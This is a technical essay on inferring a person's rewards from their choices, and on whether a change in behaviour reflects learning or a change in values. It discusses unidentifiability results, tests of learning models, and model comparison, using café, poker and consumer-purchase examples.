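Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program that contains a reward and a planner can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The absurd splits come very close to that minimum, because each one is the policy plus a few lines of code. A split that people would accept as reasonable is probably far longer, because it has to specify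 every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing the sign of the reward, and of the planner to match, adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't even tell what someone wants from what they want to avoid by choosing the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weaknesses in their argument. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable split is the shortest. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward, be short to write. Second, their claim that reasonable splits are complex is a conjecture, which they support with examples but don't prove. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on that conjecture.

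An analyst can't tell learning from value change just by preferring explanations in which the reward stays constant. A reward that is always zero is constant, and it fits any record of choices if the analyst is free to choose the planner.

Watching the person in more environments would not be enough either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that is only a matter of notation, such as adding a constant to the reward, from ambiguity that an experimenter can remove by observing the same agent in other environments. The method requires the agent to act sensibly in each environment. If the planner can be anything, it could differ in every environment, so the extra observations would not identify the reward.

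Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that pair. She calls. She may want the money and believe she will probably win, because the odds favor her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and believe he probably will, because he seems confident. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, but each comes with a sensible belief that makes calling the right move. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows what Bob is holding.

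### What modest assumptions restore

One could reply that nobody is as agnostic as the theorem requires, since people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others want and what mistakes they make. They hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind, with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

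One modest assumption is that people don't do too badly by their own standards. Lazzati and Metelli list this as one way to narrow down a reward, by keeping only those rewards under which the person's behavior falls short of the best possible by at most some amount $t$. Suppose the man loses at most 0.3 units per coffee on average through his choices. In week 10 he picks B 73 percent of the time. If A were better by $g$, he would lose an average of $0.73g$ per coffee, so $g$ can't be more than 0.41. If B is better, he loses only the 27 percent of the time he picks A, so B could be better by as much as 1.11.

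| | Lowest possible gap, A minus B | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | −0.41 | 1.11 |
| Week 10 | −1.11 | 0.41 |
| Both weeks, if his values were constant | −0.41 | 0.41 |

This rules out the original learning story, in which A was worth one unit less all along, because he would then have lost 0.73 per coffee through his week 1 choices. It doesn't rule out constant values, because he may barely care which café he goes to. The test can never rule out a gap of zero, since someone who is indifferent can't choose wrongly.

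If the analyst also knows, perhaps from asking him, that the difference between the cafés is worth at least half a unit to him one way or the other, then his values must have changed. But this conclusion depends on limiting his mistakes to 0.3 in week 1, and a person who is still learning tends to make bigger mistakes early on. If the analyst allows mistakes of up to 0.8 in week 1 and keeps the limit at 0.3 for week 10, a constant gap of −1 fits again. The analyst therefore needs an independent reason for choosing the limit on early mistakes.

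With a richer choice record, we can infer more from the same kinds of assumptions. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) studies a principal who offers an agent incentives to choose particular options while the agent is still finding out how rewarding each option is. If the incentives vary at random and the agent's choices meet certain conditions, the principal can identify the agent's true rewards up to a normalization, despite the agent's learning. The result assumes that these rewards stay fixed, so it doesn't show that the principal could detect a change in them.

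An analyst may also be able to act without knowing whether the man learned or his values changed. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the action with the least bad worst result across all the rewards that remain possible. Suppose an assistant had to order the man's coffee from one café in week 10. Ordering from A could leave him as much as 1.11 units worse off, and ordering from B at most 0.41, so the assistant should order from B in either case.

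### What to record besides choices

Before comparing the two explanations, an analyst should check that the record includes the following:

- What the agent knew at the time of each choice. For the coffee drinker, this means the reviews he had read, the prices he had seen and the cafés he had already tried. If he knew everything in week 1 that he knew in week 10, better information can't explain the change. In the poker example, the record should show whether Alice could see Bob's cards.

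- What happened after each choice, and how much of it the agent noticed. A log showing that he bought from A on Monday is much less useful than one showing that the coffee was bad. If B was closed until week 9 and he heard nothing about it, he can't have learned before then that B was good, though he may have learned that A was bad.

- Variation in the environment, so that explanations which agree under the usual conditions have a chance to disagree. Suppose the freelancer finds a job that doesn't tire him, so that he wakes up rested whatever he did the day before. On his first tired day in that job, the spring estimate predicts a 27 percent chance that he rests, and the autumn estimate predicts 69 percent.

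## Choosing assumptions about learning that data can contradict

If a learner's estimates can change in any way, a fixed reward fits every record of choices. To be able to reject learning as an explanation, an analyst therefore has to restrict how the estimates may change. Each of the restrictions below rules out some records. If an agent produces one of those records, either its reward changed or it learns in a way the analyst excluded, so concluding that its reward changed requires good reasons to believe the restriction.

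### Steady improvement

The simplest restriction is that a learner keeps getting better. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) give the example of Bob, who speaks no Japanese and tries to work out the rules of a Japanese board game by watching his friend Alice improve as she plays against her grandfather. By their definition, policy $\pi_2$ improves on $\pi_1$ if its total expected reward is higher, $J(\pi_2) > J(\pi_1)$. The inequality has to be strict because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so if ties were allowed, every record would satisfy the restriction.

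A fixed-reward learner of this kind must have one reward under which every successive policy scores higher than the last. We can check whether such a reward exists because the score is linear in the reward. Let $\rho_k(s,a)$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ under its $k$-th policy, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi_k) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_k(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad d_k = \rho_{k+1} - \rho_k$$

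and steady improvement means that some reward $r$ satisfies

$$\sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) > 0 \quad \text{for every } k$$

These are ordinary linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. A theorem that the mathematician Paul Gordan proved in 1873 describes exactly when they have no solution. It happens when there are weights $\lambda_k \geq 0$, not all zero, for which

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, d_k = 0$$

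One half of this is easy to see. If a reward made every step an improvement, the weighted sum of the improvements would be positive. But that sum must be zero when the weighted changes cancel, so no such reward exists.

The man who buys coffee from café A or café B makes choices that have no later consequences, so the visit frequencies are the shares of his coffees he buys at each café. When his share for A falls from 73 to 27 percent, the change is −0.46 for A and +0.46 for B. Any reward that rates B higher makes this an improvement, so the record passes. If he then goes back to 73 percent, the two changes add up to zero and the record fails. The record also fails if he goes back only to 40 percent, because 0.13 times the first change plus 0.46 times the second is zero.

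With more options, he can go back to an old favorite and still pass. Suppose there are three cafés, A, B and C, and his shares of visits go from 60, 20 and 20 percent to 20, 60 and 20, and then to 40, 20 and 40. His share of visits to A doubles in the last step, but if the cafés are worth 0, 1 and 3 to him, his average reward still rises from 0.8 to 1.2 to 1.4.

The test gets weaker as the number of options grows. With ten cafés, a record with nine changes will almost always pass, because nine changes among ten shares rarely cancel. Even if the changes pointed in random directions, about half of all records with 18 changes would pass. With any number of options, a man whose taste drifts steadily from A to B passes, because a learner could have made the same choices. The test can detect a change in values only if he reverses course in some way.

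A failure doesn't prove that values changed either. Ramponi and colleagues object that many reinforcement learning algorithms don't improve at every step, and that people who are learning make mistakes that can set them back. Exploration is the most obvious cause. Suppose a man gets curious about B, buys his coffee there for a month, finds it worse and returns to A. He has produced the forbidden pattern, even though he wanted good coffee throughout.

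Correcting an overestimate can also lower the score. Suppose B is really better by one unit. The man first hears nothing about B and picks it 27 percent of the time, then hears too much praise and picks it 90 percent of the time, and finally judges it correctly and picks it 73 percent of the time. The correction makes his beliefs more accurate, but he gets the worse coffee more often, because someone who follows softmax makes more mistakes when the options seem closer. Jacq and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a bonus to the score for randomness, measured by the entropy of the agent's choices. With that bonus, and $\beta = 1$, both of his steps are improvements for any advantage of B between about 0.41 and 1.52. The move from A to B and back still fails, because his choices are equally random at 73 and 27 percent, so the bonus is the same for both.

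Finally, the analyst has to estimate the shares from observed choices. With ten coffees a week, a weekly share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the estimates will often reverse direction even for someone whose policy never changed. The analyst should therefore test only changes that are too large to be noise.

### Mistakes that become rare

A more forgiving restriction allows any number of wrong turns as long as they become rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study two learners of this kind. One is a *no-regret* learner. Its regret is the reward it has lost by not taking the best action from the start, and this may grow only more slowly than the number of steps $T$:

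$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[R^*_{\text{best}} - R^*(a_t)\right] \;\leq\; f(T), \qquad \frac{f(T)}{T} \to 0$$

where $R^*_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of the best action. The other is the softmax learner described earlier, with a fixed $\beta$ and a limit on the total error of its estimates $\hat{R}_t$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \left|\hat{R}_t(a) - R^*(a)\right| \;\leq\; f(T)$$

where $f(T)$ grows no faster than some power of $T$ below 1. The two models describe different people. A man who settles on picking the better café 73 percent of the time can be a softmax learner, but he isn't a no-regret learner, because he goes on losing reward on 27 percent of his coffees forever.

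Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how well an observer can predict the reward by watching the learner. In the table, "possible" means the observer's total error can grow more slowly than $T$. The results are the same whether the learner faces one situation or many.

| What the observer tries to get right | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| The softmax policy that the reward implies | Impossible | Open |
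| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

Predicting a no-regret learner's best action is easy, because the observer can assume that it is whatever the learner did last. A learner who always takes the same action shows why the observer can't learn more than this. The learner has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others nothing, or if all the actions are worth the same. The observer can't tell these two cases apart however long it watches, so it must keep making errors in at least one of them. The open entries probably concern sharper guarantees than the one already proved. An observer whose estimate of every reward is within $x$ of the truth can lose at most $2x$ by choosing the action that looks best.

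The softmax learner is easier to read because it keeps trying everything. The observer takes the share of all choices so far that went to each action, $p_t(a)$, and finds the reward that would produce those shares under softmax:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{\log p_t(a) - \bar{\ell}_t}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}_t$ is the average of $\log p_t$ over all the actions, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\sigma$ is the total that the observer decides the rewards should add up to, since softmax choices don't reveal it. This averages over early mistakes, which matter less as the record grows. Once the learner has tried every action, the error at each step is, with probability $1 - \epsilon$,

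$$\max_a \left|R_t(a) - R^*(a)\right| \;\leq\; \frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\left(2|\mathcal{A}|(T-1)/\epsilon\right)}{t-1}} + \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\,\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}$$

The first term comes from randomness in the learner's choices and the second from the learner's errors. The number $\kappa_t$ is the smallest share any action has, either in the record or under the true reward, so the bound is worse when the learner rarely takes some action.

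The guarantee is loose. For the coffee drinker, with $\beta = 1$, $\kappa_t = 0.27$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first term is about 1.1 after 1,000 coffees, which is more than the difference between the cafés. It falls to 0.13 after 100,000. The estimate would usually be far more accurate than the guarantee implies, since 1,000 choices from a constant policy are enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.07.

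Both models assume that $R^*$ never changes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't offer a test of that assumption. But their proof contains what we need to build one. They use the fact that a softmax probability moves by at most $\beta/2$ for each unit of error in the estimates. Suppose the man picks A in a share $p$ of one block of $n$ coffees and a share $q$ of the next $n$. Whatever his true reward is, and leaving chance aside, his total error over both blocks must be at least

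$$\frac{2n\,|p-q|}{\beta}$$

If the blocks have 200 coffees each and the shares are 73 and 27 percent, his total error is at least 184. An analyst who stated beforehand that the error would be at most $2\sqrt{T}$, or 40, can reject this kind of fixed-reward learner. With a limit of $20\sqrt{T}$, or 400, the analyst can't, because the record then fits a man who overrated A for 200 coffees before learning he was wrong. The test's power depends entirely on the allowed error, so the analyst needs evidence about how fast people usually learn something like this.

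An analyst can test the no-regret assumption only after ruling out indifference, as with the earlier limit on average mistakes. If the cafés differ by at least half a unit, then under an allowance of $2\sqrt{T}$ the man can choose the worse café at most 80 times in 400. He chose each about 200 times, so he exceeded the allowance whichever café was worse.

If the analyst assumes only that errors will eventually become rare, no finite record can refute this. Whatever the man chose for his first 10,000 coffees, he could choose correctly every time after that, and his total error would stop growing. Even an endless record can't reveal a single lasting change of values, because the analyst can take the man's final reward as the true one and count his earlier choices as a finite number of mistakes. Only a reward that keeps changing contradicts the assumption. To detect this, the analyst has to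 compare blocks of choices, because if a man switches between two cafés every month forever, his overall share of visits to each settles near 50 percent.

Even with a fixed reward, some people's choices may never settle. If the cafés keep changing their beans, a good learner should keep changing his choices too. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to what they already believed when they learn something new. Their beliefs follow the most recent signals instead of converging, so one bad cup could send such a man to the other café after years of good ones. Taking more care over time can also shift the shares, because it raises $\beta$.

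### Bayesian updating

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule from an accurate prior can't predict which way her own estimate will move. If she expected to rate café B higher next month, she would already rate it higher today. Writing $v_t$ for her estimate at time $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v_{t+1} \mid \text{what she knows at } t\right] = v_t$$

A record in which estimates move in a predictable direction therefore contradicts Bayesian learning. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that the same property limits how much estimates can move. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of what she believes at time $t$, then

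$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (v_{t+1} - v_t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_0^2 - \sigma_T^2\right]$$

On average, the sum of her squared movements equals the fall in her uncertainty. Each movement averages zero given everything before it, so the movements are uncorrelated and their squares add up, on average, to the square of the total movement. The average square of the total movement equals the average amount of her initial uncertainty that she has resolved.

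Suppose a newcomer's belief about the gap between the cafés is a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each day she tries both and gets a reading of the gap whose noise also has a variance of 1. Her variance falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, so the expected squared movements of her estimate are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These shrink as she learns, and their sum never exceeds 1, however long she continues.

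The man who rated A one unit above B and later one unit below moved by 2 units, or 4 when squared. If his prior variance was 1, this is surprising but possible, since about 5 percent of Bayesians who eventually learn the whole truth will end up at least that far from where they started. But if an analyst followed many such people and found an average squared shift of 4, that would be at least four times what Bayesian learning allows. The shift would be too large even if half of them moved each way and their average movement was zero. If they all moved from A to B, the direction of their movement would also be predictable.

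This works only if the analyst knows the scale of the uncertainty. In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of estimates can be highly probable for some Bayesian if there is no limit on what the outcomes might be worth. With a limit, the analyst can test for Bayesian learning even without knowing the variance. If the gap must lie between −2 and 2 and people start with an estimate of 1, their expected squared movement is at most $(2-1)(1+2) = 3$, so an average of 4 is still too much for Bayesians.

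Asking people for probabilities avoids the problem, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. The variance of a yes-or-no belief held with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so someone who starts at 50 percent should have a total squared movement of 0.25 on average. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a Bayesian who starts there has at most a 5 percent chance of a total above about 2.07. If the man reported each week how likely he was to prefer B once he knew both cafés well, six swings between 20 and 80 percent would be enough on their own to reject Bayesian updating.

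The test assumes that the prior is right on average. Suppose an advertisement convinces everyone in town that A is probably better by one unit, when B is better by one unit for all of them. If they all learn the truth, each has a squared shift of 4, although each updated by Bayes' rule and nobody's values changed. Following more people from the same town doesn't help, because they all started with the same mistake. The analyst would need people who got their first impressions from different sources. Someone with wrong beliefs can also pass the test. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who misses a piece of information still satisfies the equation, because her beliefs match those of a Bayesian who never received it.

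People also don't update exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The forecasters were estimating the chance of an event, not how much they would like it, so changing tastes can't easily explain the excess. An analyst should therefore expect some excess movement from ordinary learners. The amount probably depends on how strong the signal is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. One cup of coffee is a weak signal about a café, so coffee drinkers could exceed the Bayesian limit by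 more than the forecasters did.

A more serious difficulty is that a choice record contains choices, not estimates. The analyst can infer an estimate from the log-odds of the choices, but this adds noise. Independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ add $2\sigma^2$ to each squared movement. With ten coffees a week and a 73 percent share, the errors add about 1 for every pair of weeks compared, as much as the newcomer's learning could produce in a lifetime. Comparing blocks of 200 coffees reduces the added noise to about 0.05 per pair.

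The log-odds also give the estimate multiplied by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 2 rather than 1, the man's estimate moved by only 1 unit, from +0.5 to −0.5, and an average squared shift of 4 becomes 1, which Bayesian learning allows. So before using this test on choices, the analyst needs separate evidence of how closely people's choices follow their estimates.

### Known update rules

The strictest assumptions specify exactly how the agent revises its policy, so data can contradict them in the most ways. Ramponi and colleagues assume the policy gradient, under which each revision must raise expected reward as fast as possible. If the learning rate is constant, the man's log-odds of choosing one café over the other must change almost three times as much in a step taken at even odds as in one taken at 90 percent, so his record can contradict the assumption even if he never reverses course. Jacq and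 colleagues assume instead that the agent correctly evaluates its current policy and then applies softmax to the result. They prove that two successive policies then determine the reward up to potential shaping, so every later pair must imply the same reward. Such an agent would reach its final policy for the cafés in one step, and any second change would refute the assumption. But a person who learns by some other rule would fail these tests even if their values never changed. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that the agent uses a gradient rule with a small learning rate that the observer knows. That may be realistic for a program whose training code the observer has read, but it is hardly realistic for a person choosing between cafés.

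An analyst should prefer an assumption about learning for which she can rule out, in the case at hand, causes of failure other than a change in values.

| Assumption about the learner | Pattern it forbids | Innocent causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy improves on the last | Changes that cancel when suitably weighted, such as A to B and back to A | Exploration, correcting an overestimate, chance in the observed shares |
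| Regret stays within a stated allowance, and the options differ by a known minimum | Choosing the worse option more often than the allowance permits | Slower learning than the analyst allowed, options that keep changing in quality |
| Softmax estimates converge within a stated allowance | Shares that differ between blocks of choices by more than the allowance permits | The same two causes, growing care, overweighting recent experience |
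| Bayesian updating from an accurate prior | Estimates that move in a predictable direction, or whose squared movement exceeds the fall in variance on average | A mistaken prior that many people share, overreaction to weak signals, noise in estimates inferred from choices |
| A known update rule | Steps of the wrong direction or size, or pairs of policies that imply different rewards | A different learning rule, a learning rate that varies |

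## Fitting a learning model and a changing-reward model to the same choices

A forbidden pattern is evidence against learning, but it doesn't show that a change in values would explain the record better. To compare the two explanations, an analyst has to model each and fit both models to the same choices.

### Writing the models and testing them on simulated people

Suppose the man choosing between cafés A and B cares about how the coffee tastes and how fast the service is. Let $\phi(o)$ hold the taste and speed of one visit, $m_t(a)$ the taste and speed he expects from café $a$, and $w_t$ the weight he gives to each. His estimate of a café's value is

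$$\hat{Q}_t(a) = w_t \cdot m_t(a)$$

and softmax turns the estimates into choices. After each visit, his expectations and weights may change:

$$m_{t+1}(a_t) = m_t(a_t) + \alpha\left[\phi(o_t) - m_t(a_t)\right], \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is his learning rate and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random step with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learning model sets $\sigma$ to zero, so his weights never change. The changing-reward model sets $\alpha$ to zero and assumes that he already knows what each café is like on average. A hybrid model estimates both $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ from the data.

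The models differ most in how they predict he will respond to outcomes. In the learning model, if he values speed, an unusually slow visit to A makes him less likely to go back. In the changing-reward model, the slow visit makes no difference, because he already knew how often A is slow. The analyst therefore needs a record of what happened on each visit.

Before fitting real choices, the analyst should simulate as many choices from each model as the real record contains, and check that the fitting procedure identifies the model that generated them. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), a study of human learning, includes a check of this kind. It simulated behavior from each candidate model five times per set of parameters, then counted how often the model that generated the behavior also fitted it best, after a penalty for extra parameters.

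If the procedure works on simulated people, the analyst fits the models to the earlier part of the real record and compares the probabilities they assign to the later choices. Holding out choices at random would be a weaker test, because a flexible model can predict a missing choice from the ones just before and after it.

Giles and Chan tried the learning half of this procedure in 2020. For each reward on a list of candidates, their observer computed how a learner with that reward would have responded to everything that had happened so far. It then raised the probability of the candidates that best predicted the next actions.

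In one small environment, four possible rewards differed only by potential shaping, so an expert would behave identically under all four. An observer could not tell which reward was the true one by watching an expert, but it was almost certain after watching 500 runs by a learner with $\beta = 5$. This worked because shaping changes the rewards the learner used to update its estimates, and the observer knew that those estimates started at zero. If the estimates could start anywhere, shifting them by the potential would cancel the effect of the shaping, and the observer would again be unable to tell the four rewards apart.

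The observer could also be wrong about some details of the learning and still gain evidence for the true reward. In the five-by-five grid, one setting of the learning rule controls how much the learner relies on its own earlier estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, observers who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still raised the probability they gave the true reward from 4 percent to at least 20 percent. But every candidate reward was constant, so these simulations didn't test whether the observer could distinguish a learner from someone whose values were changing.

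### Limiting how the reward can change

A reward that can change freely at every step fits any record, so the changing-reward model needs restrictions too. One option is to allow as few switches as possible. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards that explain a policy $\pi_t$ are exactly those of the form

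$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nu_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

where $\nu_t$ can be any function of the situation, except that it is zero once the task is over. These equations are linear, so a computer can easily check whether one constant reward explains a whole stretch of time. The algorithm starts at the last step and extends the stretch backward as far as a constant reward will fit. It records a switch there and begins a new stretch.

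Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. Making each stretch as long as possible works because a reward that fits a long stretch also fits every part of it, so ending a stretch early can never reduce the number of switches needed later.

The guarantee covers only the number of switches and doesn't extend to their cause. The man's coffee today doesn't affect his options tomorrow, so a constant reward fits a stretch of time only if his choice probabilities stay the same throughout. If he gradually learned which café was better, and his probabilities differed in each of four months, the algorithm would report three changes in his values.

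The guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows the policy exactly. In a simulated grid with five true switches, the algorithm found all five from 8 million recorded runs, an average of 3.5 from 1 million, and an average of 1.1 from 200,000. It never found more than five. With less data, the algorithm has to allow wider margins of error, so a history with fewer switches can fit within them. An analyst who finds one switch in a small record therefore shouldn't conclude that there was only one.

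Another restriction is to build the reward at every point in time from the same few features, so that only their weights can change. Shehab and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent whose desires to reach home and water varied, and recovered both features without knowing them in advance. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also uses changing weights on shared features, and applies its method to mice in a maze. But a mouse may still be learning its way around, and a model in which only the weights can change would probably attribute some of that learning to changes in what the mouse wants.

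A third restriction is that the weights change smoothly, as with the random steps $\varepsilon_t$ above. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, a weight typically moves about 2 units in 400 steps, so a sudden reversal is very unlikely. This restriction suits a taste that fades over the years, but not an abrupt change in values after the birth of a baby.

The analyst's estimate also has to keep up with the reward. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies an observer who adjusts an estimate by a fixed step size $\mu$ while the reward jumps at random among several versions, at a rate $\eta$. The observer doesn't know when the jumps happen or how likely they are. For small steps, there are three cases:

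- If $\eta$ is much smaller than $\mu$, the reward hardly changes while the observer is estimating it, so it can be treated as constant.
- If the two are similar, the process that produces the estimates switches along with the reward.
- If $\eta$ is much larger than $\mu$, the observer recovers only an average of the versions, weighted by how much of the time each one applies.

In the last case, the estimate may be a reward that the agent never had. For example, someone who alternates quickly between wanting company and wanting solitude would appear mildly interested in both.

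Krishnamurthy's observer sees the agent's behavior and noisy measurements of how the agent's reward would change if it adjusted that behavior slightly. The agent uses the same measurements to improve, so it can be learning while its reward jumps. The observer can follow the jumps because the measurements come from the current reward, but a record of someone's coffee purchases contains no such measurements.

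### The smallest change in taste that explains the purchases

Economists can also ask how much someone's tastes must have changed, without modeling when or why. Suppose a pack of cigarettes and a basket of food each cost £1, and a man with £10 buys six packs and four baskets. Later, cigarettes cost 50p, and he spends £8 on two packs and seven baskets. He could have afforded either combination both times, since the later one would have cost £9 at the original prices and the earlier one would have cost £7 at the new prices. If he always prefers having more, no stable taste explains both choices. They become consistent if his willingness to pay for a pack has fallen by more than 25p, so that he later acts as though a pack costs more than 75p.

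Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, turn this idea into a general method. They write the utility of a combination of goods $q$ at time $t$ as

$$u_t(q) = v(q) + \tau_t\, q_1$$

where $v$ never changes, $q_1$ is the quantity of one good, such as tobacco, and $\tau_t$ is the taste for it. They prove that if the quantity of that good is different in every period, changes in $\tau_t$ can explain any record of prices and purchases. Finding a set of taste changes that fits is therefore no evidence that tastes changed. Instead, they look for the smallest changes that would explain the purchases, measured by the sum of the squares of $\tau_t$. If the sum is zero, stable tastes are enough.

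They applied the method to British spending surveys from 1980 to 2000, following the cohort aged 25 to 35 in 1980. Tobacco became more expensive relative to other goods, but the price rise alone couldn't explain the fall in smoking in any group. More educated people had moved further away from tobacco. This difference was statistically significant among light and moderate smokers, but not among heavy smokers. After they also accounted for drinking, it remained significant only among moderate smokers who drank little. Each survey covered different households, so the researchers had to assume that people kept the same rank from lightest to heaviest smoker. Panels that follow the same households can avoid this assumption.

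What Adams and colleagues call a change in taste could be learning under the definitions used here. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45 to 83 percent among the more educated and from 40 to 72 percent among the less educated. Adams and colleagues suggest that information may be linked to the changes they found, but leave testing this to later work. Their method estimates the part of the fall in smoking that prices can't explain, which includes both learning and value change.

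### Comparing curves in four blocks of choices

Suppose the record contains only the man's choices, in four blocks of 20. He picks café A 15, 10, 6 and 5 times. We can compare models of his chance of picking A with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log L + k \log n$$

Here $L$ is the probability the fitted model gives to the record, $k$ is the model's number of parameters and $n$ is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. With 80 choices, each parameter adds 4.4 to the score.

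| His chance of picking A | Parameters | $-2 \log L$ | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is constant | 1 | 110.1 | 114.5 |
| Approaches a limit exponentially | 3 | 97.2 | 110.4 |
| Switches once, after block 1 | 3 | 100.2 | 113.3 |
| Switches once, after block 2 | 3 | 100.0 | 113.1 |
| Has a separate value in each block | 4 | 97.1 | 114.7 |

In the exponential model, the gap between his estimates of A and B starts at 1.1 and approaches −1.7, closing about 41 percent of the remaining distance with each block. With $\beta = 1$, his chances of picking A in successive blocks are 75, 49, 32 and 24 percent. The model fits almost as well as one with a separate value for each block and uses one fewer parameter. A switch has three parameters: its date and the chances of picking A before and after it.

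It would be natural to conclude that the man was learning, since the gap changes quickly at first and then levels off:

$$g_k = -1.7 + 2.8 \times 0.59^{\,k-1}$$

If he was learning, A was worth 1.7 units less than B all along, and $g_k$ is his estimate of the difference in block $k$. If he instead knew both cafés perfectly and his values drifted, $g_k$ is the true difference in block $k$. Both interpretations have the same choice probabilities and the same number of parameters, so the BIC is exactly 110.4 for each. A single switch is just as ambiguous, because he could have changed his mind about what he wanted or read one convincing review. The BIC favors a curve here, but we can't use it to tell whether learning or changing values caused the curve.

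Testing the models on later choices doesn't solve this, because explanations that share a curve make the same predictions. It does show how little 80 choices can establish about the curve. If we fit the models to the first three blocks, the exponential model predicts an 18 percent chance of picking A in the fourth, and the best single switch predicts 40 percent. He picked A 25 percent of the time. These choices were about twice as probable under the exponential model as under the switch, but they were slightly more probable still if we assume he kept picking A at his block 3 rate of 30 percent.

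Even if we knew he was learning, we couldn't say much about his true preference. The limit of −1.7 has a standard error of about 2 units, so it could easily be zero.

### Signs that the comparison has failed

Analysts should be wary of a conclusion that depends on how likely they thought a switch was beforehand. In this record, the BIC difference of 2.8 favors the exponential curve over a switch after block 2 by roughly four to one. An analyst who initially thought a sudden switch was ten times as likely as gradual change would still favor the switch afterward, by about 2.5 to one. The analyst should repeat the comparison with several plausible priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

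The procedure may also classify some simulated learners as people whose values drifted. Suppose it does this to 30 percent of simulated learners and correctly identifies 70 percent of simulated drifters. If it classifies the real person as a drifter, the odds of drift should rise only by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The analyst should include fast learners in the simulations, because someone who learns most of what matters in a few visits can look like someone whose values suddenly switched.

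The hybrid model can also fail to divide the change between its two causes. Since it multiplies weights by expectations, a lower weight on taste can have much the same effect as a lower opinion of A's coffee. In the four-block example, the gap moves about 2.2 units toward B between the first block and the last, and learning could account for any share of that, from none to all, without changing the fit. The analyst can check for this by fixing the share due to learning at several values and refitting the model each time. If the fit hardly changes, the record contains almost no information about the share.

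The analyst should then keep both explanations and give each a probability. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, take this approach to people who may be misinformed or inconsistent. They infer preferences over a range of possible models of the person, so when the person's actions are ambiguous, the inferred preferences remain uncertain.

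## Separating learning, loyalty and stable taste in purchase data

For decades, companies such as Nielsen have recorded what households buy at the supermarket, along with the prices and displays they saw there. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand* (Keane, 2013) identifies the most obvious pattern in these records as households buying the same brands repeatedly. A household that buys brand A of margarine month after month may always have liked A best. Or buying A may have made the household like it more, which economists call loyalty or habit. Or the household, having learned that A is good, may see no reason to risk an unfamiliar brand.

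Stable taste, loyalty and learning imply different responses to a temporary discount. Suppose a shop halves the price of brand B for a week, and a household that usually buys brand A tries B. If its tastes are stable and it already knew both brands, it returns to A when the price goes back up. If buying creates loyalty, it may keep buying B at full price. If it is learning, it will keep buying B only if B was better than the household expected.

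If an outcome is described only as a brand at a price, loyalty in this sense is a change in the household's values caused by its own purchases.

### Whether past purchases matter at all

Before asking how past purchases affect present ones, an analyst has to show that they have any effect. The economist James Heckman, who studied this problem in employment records, distinguished true from spurious state dependence. State dependence is true if past choices influence the present one and spurious if they only predict it. Learning and loyalty both produce true state dependence, while lasting differences in taste that the analyst doesn't observe, called heterogeneity, produce the spurious kind.

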